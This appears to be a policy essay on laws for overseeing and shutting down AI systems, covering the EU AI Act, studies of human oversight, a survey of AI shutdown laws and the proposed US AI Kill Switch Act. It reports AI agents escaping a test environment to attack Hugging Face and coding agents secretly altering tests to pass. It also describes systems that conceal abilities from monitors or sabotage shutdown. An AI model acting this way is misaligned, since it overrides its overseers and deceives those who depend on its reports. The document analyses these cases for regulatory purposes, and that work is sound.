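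The Act divides these duties between a system's provider, which develops it and sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If a software company sells a supermarket chain a program that ranks job applicants, the software company must build in the means of oversight, where technically feasible, and tell the chain about any further measures the chain should take. The chain must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

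The chain must also monitor the program. If it has reason to think that the program may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend its own use and inform the provider or distributor and the public authority. But the provider writes those instructions, and Perez points out that the Act gives the deployer no independent way to find such risks. A supermarket chain can't inspect the model behind its hiring software. Perez contrasts this with aviation, where an airline doesn't build its aircraft but does employ engineers and monitor flight data, and accident investigators are independent of both the airline and the manufacturer.

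If the chain puts its own name on the program or substantially modifies it, the chain becomes the provider and must supply a working stop. The software company may still run the model on its own servers, but it then only has to give the chain cooperation, information and reasonable technical access. Perez notes that the duty to supply a stop can therefore move to the party less able to stop the system.

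### Can people do what these laws ask?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, while others emphasize a person's discretion to override the algorithm or require meaningful human involvement. Green argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies make matters worse, because they let agencies justify faulty or controversial algorithms by pointing to a safeguard that doesn't work, and let both agencies and vendors avoid responsibility when something goes wrong. This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, except that a law puts the person in that position.

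*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination by AI systems. In the experiment, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system that either discriminated or had been programmed to be fair. Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. With the fair system, their choices were less biased by gender, though their own biases still had an effect. In later interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests before fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override the system.

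The participants weren't necessarily careless, because discrimination is very hard to see in individual cases. Suppose men and women are equally qualified, but a program recommends a man 60% of the time. In 20 recommendations it will pick about 12 men, and a fair program would pick at least that many about a quarter of the time by chance. In 1,000 recommendations it will pick about 600, which a fair program would almost never do. The chain's head office or a regulator could find the bias by counting, but a manager who sees a few candidates a week would almost certainly miss it. Overriding single decisions is therefore the wrong way to correct this kind of error, however well the manager understands the software.

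Green would make agencies justify their use of an algorithm before they adopt it, show evidence that any human oversight they propose works, and then submit the case to public review. His general claim about the limits of human oversight is too broad for some of the evidence. The Allegheny County screeners made up for a fault that nobody had told them about, and the Dane County judge required less needless bail than the algorithm would have. But his remedy doesn't depend on people always failing, because it only requires an agency to find out whether its own staff can do the job. Experiments like the one at Ohio State show how to test this.

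In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price agree that adding a person to an algorithm often fails to combine the strengths of both. But lawmakers add people for many reasons, and the professors list nine roles, including correcting errors, keeping a system safe when it breaks down, justifying a decision, protecting the dignity of the person it affects, taking responsibility and slowing a process down. They argue that a law should specify which role the person is meant to fill, and should regulate person and machine as one system, as older laws do for railways and nuclear plants.

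If a law stated the overseer's role, its requirements would change. If the supermarket's manager is there to correct errors, the chain should measure how many she corrects and how many good recommendations she makes worse. If she is there so that a rejected applicant can talk to a person, she needs time to listen and the power to change the result, and her accuracy compared with the software's matters less. The only purpose Article 14 gives is reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so companies have to guess which of these jobs the overseer has.

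Crootof, Kaminski and Price, like Green, would replace a general demand for human involvement with one that somebody can check. They differ mainly in where they start. Green doubts that an agency should use an algorithm at all until it has shown that the safeguard works, while Crootof and her colleagues concentrate on designing the person's job properly. Showing first that the safeguard works seems right for a public agency with power over people's benefits or liberty, because once the algorithm is running, the agency has an incentive to believe that its overseers are coping.

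### What the Act leaves open

Article 14's stop button belongs to the overseer the deployer chooses. According to Perez, no public authority can press it or order someone else to. Authorities have slower powers over whether a system stays in use or on the market. If a system breaks the rules, the national authority can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period of up to fifteen working days, and must act itself if the company does not. It can also demand action against a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. A recall can include disabling a system that customers are already using. The European Commission can order the provider of a general-purpose model, the kind that many other products are built on, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever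 is higher.

These powers suit a biased hiring program better than an AI agent that is breaking into computers. A provider has up to fifteen days to report a serious incident to the authority, ten if somebody has died, and two if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The AI agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, so under the fifteen-day deadline the authority might hear of a similar attack almost two weeks after it ended.

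The Act is also vague about the evidence that justifies a stop. The deployer decides for itself whether it has "reason to consider" that a system presents a risk, and a company that relies on the program for hiring has an incentive to decide that it doesn't. A person harmed by the system can ask for an explanation of its role in the decision and complain to the authority, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account.

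The Act also does not define a safe state or specify who may restart a system and on what evidence. This hardly matters for the hiring program, since the chain can go back to reading applications. For software that helps balance a power grid, the state in which it halts and the decision to restart it may be the most dangerous parts of the procedure.

The Act's introduction is better on one point, because it states that high-risk systems should have built-in limits that the system itself cannot override. This matches the conclusion that a stop should work without depending on the system being stopped. Such introductory text guides how courts read a European law but creates no duty of its own.

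### Seven laws out of forty

Other countries have not filled these gaps. Perez surveyed forty laws, treaties, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or be able to stop it. Several of the forty are not yet in force.

| Law | Who can stop it or order a stop | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | overseer or deployer; authorities can order a withdrawal or recall | risk or breach of the rules |
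| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | head of any central government agency | imminent harm to life or body |
| South Korea, Framework Act on AI | science minister | breach of safety duties, after an investigation |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | developer, provider or state agency | serious incident |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | provider or regulators | illegal content; refusal to correct it |
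| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | provider or regulators | major security threat; refusal to correct faults |
| California AI Transparency Act | provider, by revoking a customer's licence | customer disables the labelling of AI content |

Only the EU Act, South Korea's older law and Vietnam's law deal with stopping a system while it is running. The other laws apply to a service, certain content or one customer's right to use a system. California's law is the furthest from an emergency stop, because it gives a provider 96 hours to revoke a customer's licence and the system keeps running for everyone else.

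South Korea comes closest to a public emergency stop. An agency can require a company to activate an emergency shutdown, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so a company could presumably answer that it has none. Perez also doubts that the arrangement would work in a real emergency, because any agency may act but none is responsible for being ready to. He considers Vietnam's division of duties the most complete. After a serious incident, the developer and provider must fix, suspend or recall the system and tell the authorities, who can also order a suspension.

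The figure of seven out of forty slightly understates how much the law covers. Thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots, all dealing with users in distress. Counting them as one would make the figure seven out of 28. Another nine are technical standards or company policies, which aren't binding in the way a law is. Perez also left out laws that regulate activities in which people now use AI. A Texas transport law, for example, tells officials to suspend or restrict an automated vehicle's authorisation if it is not safe to operate. US regulators also grounded the 737 MAX without any law on AI.

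His conclusion holds better for AI agents that work across many computers, since no older regulator is responsible for them. Perez lists six places where somebody could stop such an agent: the model, the agent's connections to its tools, the server its program runs on, the servers the model runs on, the processors and the power supply. No law in force covers the servers, processors or power supply, and none provides for stopping an agent at several places at once. The EU requires companies to notify one another of a danger in a certain order, but doesn't require any of them to confirm that the system has stopped.

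Companies' own policies don't make up for this. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each published a framework for dangerous capabilities. Perez finds that all three deal with delaying or withholding a model. None commits the company to being able to stop a model that customers are already using.

### American proposals for the most capable models

The United States has no law that lets an official stop a running AI system as such. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to new models, but expressly declined to authorise compulsory approval before release. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 recommends audits and internal controls and contains nothing on halting a system. (Britain had no binding AI statute at all as of July 2026, by Perez's count.)

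A California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut down a model, its training and every copy or adapted version under their control. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would carry out a shutdown, and to consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. The state's later law, S.B. 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will require the same from January 2027. Neither law specifies what officials should do with a report or gives them power to interrupt the model.

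The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US Congress, would give a public authority that power. It would apply to companies that offer others an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous calendar year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from answering, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or uses, and shut the system down.

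The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order any of these steps once a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
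- the system conceals an ability, intention or action from the mechanisms that monitor it or shut it down
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* described this as a power to act when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm. The bill's text is much broader, because only the second kind of incident requires any harm. A coding agent that secretly altered a test to make its program pass would arguably be pursuing an unintended goal, and probably thousands of agents do something similar every day. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, so an altered test would not be expected to lead to a national shutdown. But if incidents this common qualify, the decision to act would depend mainly on the Secretary's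 judgement.

The bill is narrow in other ways. It seems not to cover a model that a company uses only internally, because it applies only if the company offers the system to others. Read literally, it may also miss a newly released model, because that model earned nothing in the previous year, although the Department of Homeland Security would update the definitions annually. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, so OpenAI could have argued that the power did not apply. The government could have replied that the exclusion covers only tests in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026), lawmakers cited that breach in support of the bill. But the text on its sponsor's website is dated 13 July, three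 days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which may explain why the bill fits the case poorly.

The bill's verification requirements go further than the European Act's. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating records, tell users about the order where practicable, and confirm that it had carried the order out. Officials would then check compliance through audits, operating data, inspections or forensic review. Disobeying an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day. That maximum is about fifteen times the daily revenue of a company with $500 million in annual revenue. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day and might decide it could afford the fine.

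The bill would not require a company to stop anything until the Secretary ordered it to. After an incident, the company would only have to report it within 15 days, and the Secretary could hardly order a stop before hearing of the problem. The bill has no clause on when the model may return to use and sets no expiry date for the Secretary's orders.

The bill was introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, according to Congress's official record. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. Perez reports that it was still in a subcommittee in early October.

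The AI Emergency Button Act, from the Republican senator John Kennedy, would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch but would let the developer decide when to use it, as Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports. Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and his fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it. The Senate could still hold an ordinary vote on the bill later. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* reports that Kennedy conceded his bill was imperfect but called it necessary.

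Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology before imposing such a broad duty, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the dangers, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as another delay. The cost threshold in the House bill addresses part of Paul's objection, because ordinary prescribing software costs far less than $100 million in computing power to develop. But the bill also covers companies whose products incorporate a large model, and a medical product built on one would stop working if the model did.

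If the developer holds the switch, the government does not control it, but the developer loses money whenever it uses the switch. In more than a third of the incidents in which Perez found that nobody stopped the system, somebody could have. Requiring developers to have a switch does not address those cases.

California's PAUSE Act, a much smaller proposal that also failed to become law, had the clearest rule about resuming operation. It dealt with companion chatbots. If a user showed credible signs of a crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop talking to that user until a human moderator had read the exchange and decided what to do. The moderator would have worked for the chatbot's operator, so the company would still have made the decision.

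### Is a compulsory shutdown worth the risk?

Supporters quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu argue that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down, and they want Congress to act before a crisis. They also predict that developers who can stop their agents will release products faster and win customers. That prediction is a sales forecast, but their argument about the law is hard to dispute. In the incidents in Perez's data where a highly independent system kept running because no stop was available, what was missing was usually the technology to stop it. Nobody can build that technology during an emergency, so there is a good case for requiring it beforehand, whoever gets the authority to use it.

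The authority to order a stop is harder to justify, because a shutdown also harms everybody who depends on the system. Suppose switching off a widely used model costs its customers $50 million a day. A week-long stop would then cost $350 million, which is worth paying to remove a 10% chance of a $5 billion disaster but not a 1% chance. Officials would have to estimate that chance within hours, mostly from the company's own evidence.

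The House bill offers ways to reduce the damage a stop would cause. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, officials could first tell a company to limit access, reduce the system's computing power or disable one capability, and developers might have to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. These measures would have helped the British customers who lost two Anthropic models without warning in June. But the bill mentions backups and the danger to critical infrastructure only as matters to consider when the department writes its general rules. An emergency order has to be proportionate to the incident, but the bill doesn't separately require the Secretary to weigh the disruption a stop would cause. This is a serious omission that a short amendment could correct.

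A government could also misuse the power, for instance to punish a company for criticising it or refusing it a contract. Under the House bill, the Secretary decides whether an incident has happened, issues the order and hears the company's first appeal. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force meanwhile, and the appeal fails if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The Secretary must report the reasons for each order to Congress, but non-public information from the company is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so the public might never see the evidence.

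These protections are weak, but Anthropic had fewer in June, when the government used export controls and never published its order. Supporters can fairly say that a government willing to stop a model will find a way, and that a law at least sets conditions. However, the bill would give the government a new power without limiting export controls, so an official who found the bill's conditions inconvenient could use export controls instead.

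Perez proposes tighter limits. An emergency order should name the activity to be stopped, spare other users as far as possible, give its reasons and state the conditions for resuming. It should also expire after a short period unless the government shows again that it is necessary. The expiry rule would protect companies most, because the government would have to produce new evidence to keep a model offline. But an order could expire while the danger is still real if the evidence is slow to arrive, so the first period would have to be long enough for a proper investigation.

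An attacker who forged a shutdown order, or broke into the system that carries it out, could switch off a service that hospitals and banks rely on. Perez therefore wants companies to verify who sent a command and whether the sender has the authority to give it, using equipment the AI agent can't reach. The House bill keeps this risk fairly low. Anadolu Agency reports that Homeland Security would get no direct access to developers' servers, so an attacker with stolen government passwords would still have to deceive the company. Developers can already shut down models that run on their own servers, so a duty to maintain that ability adds little for an attacker to exploit.

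The same design leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download. Lieu's office has said the bill as written would not affect them, because a developer can't repair or recall copies that are already on other people's computers. If shutdown orders cover the largest companies but not open-weight models, some users who want to avoid a stop will choose those models.

Some researchers propose stopping those copies through the hardware. Perez describes proposals for AI processors that work only while they hold a licence that the manufacturer or a regulator regularly renews. If the licence wasn't renewed, a dangerous system would stop even if its owner refused to cooperate. But a fault in the renewal service would also stop systems that were working properly, and anyone who gained control of the service could stop many systems at once. A hospital that relied on such processors would need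 to be able to work without them.
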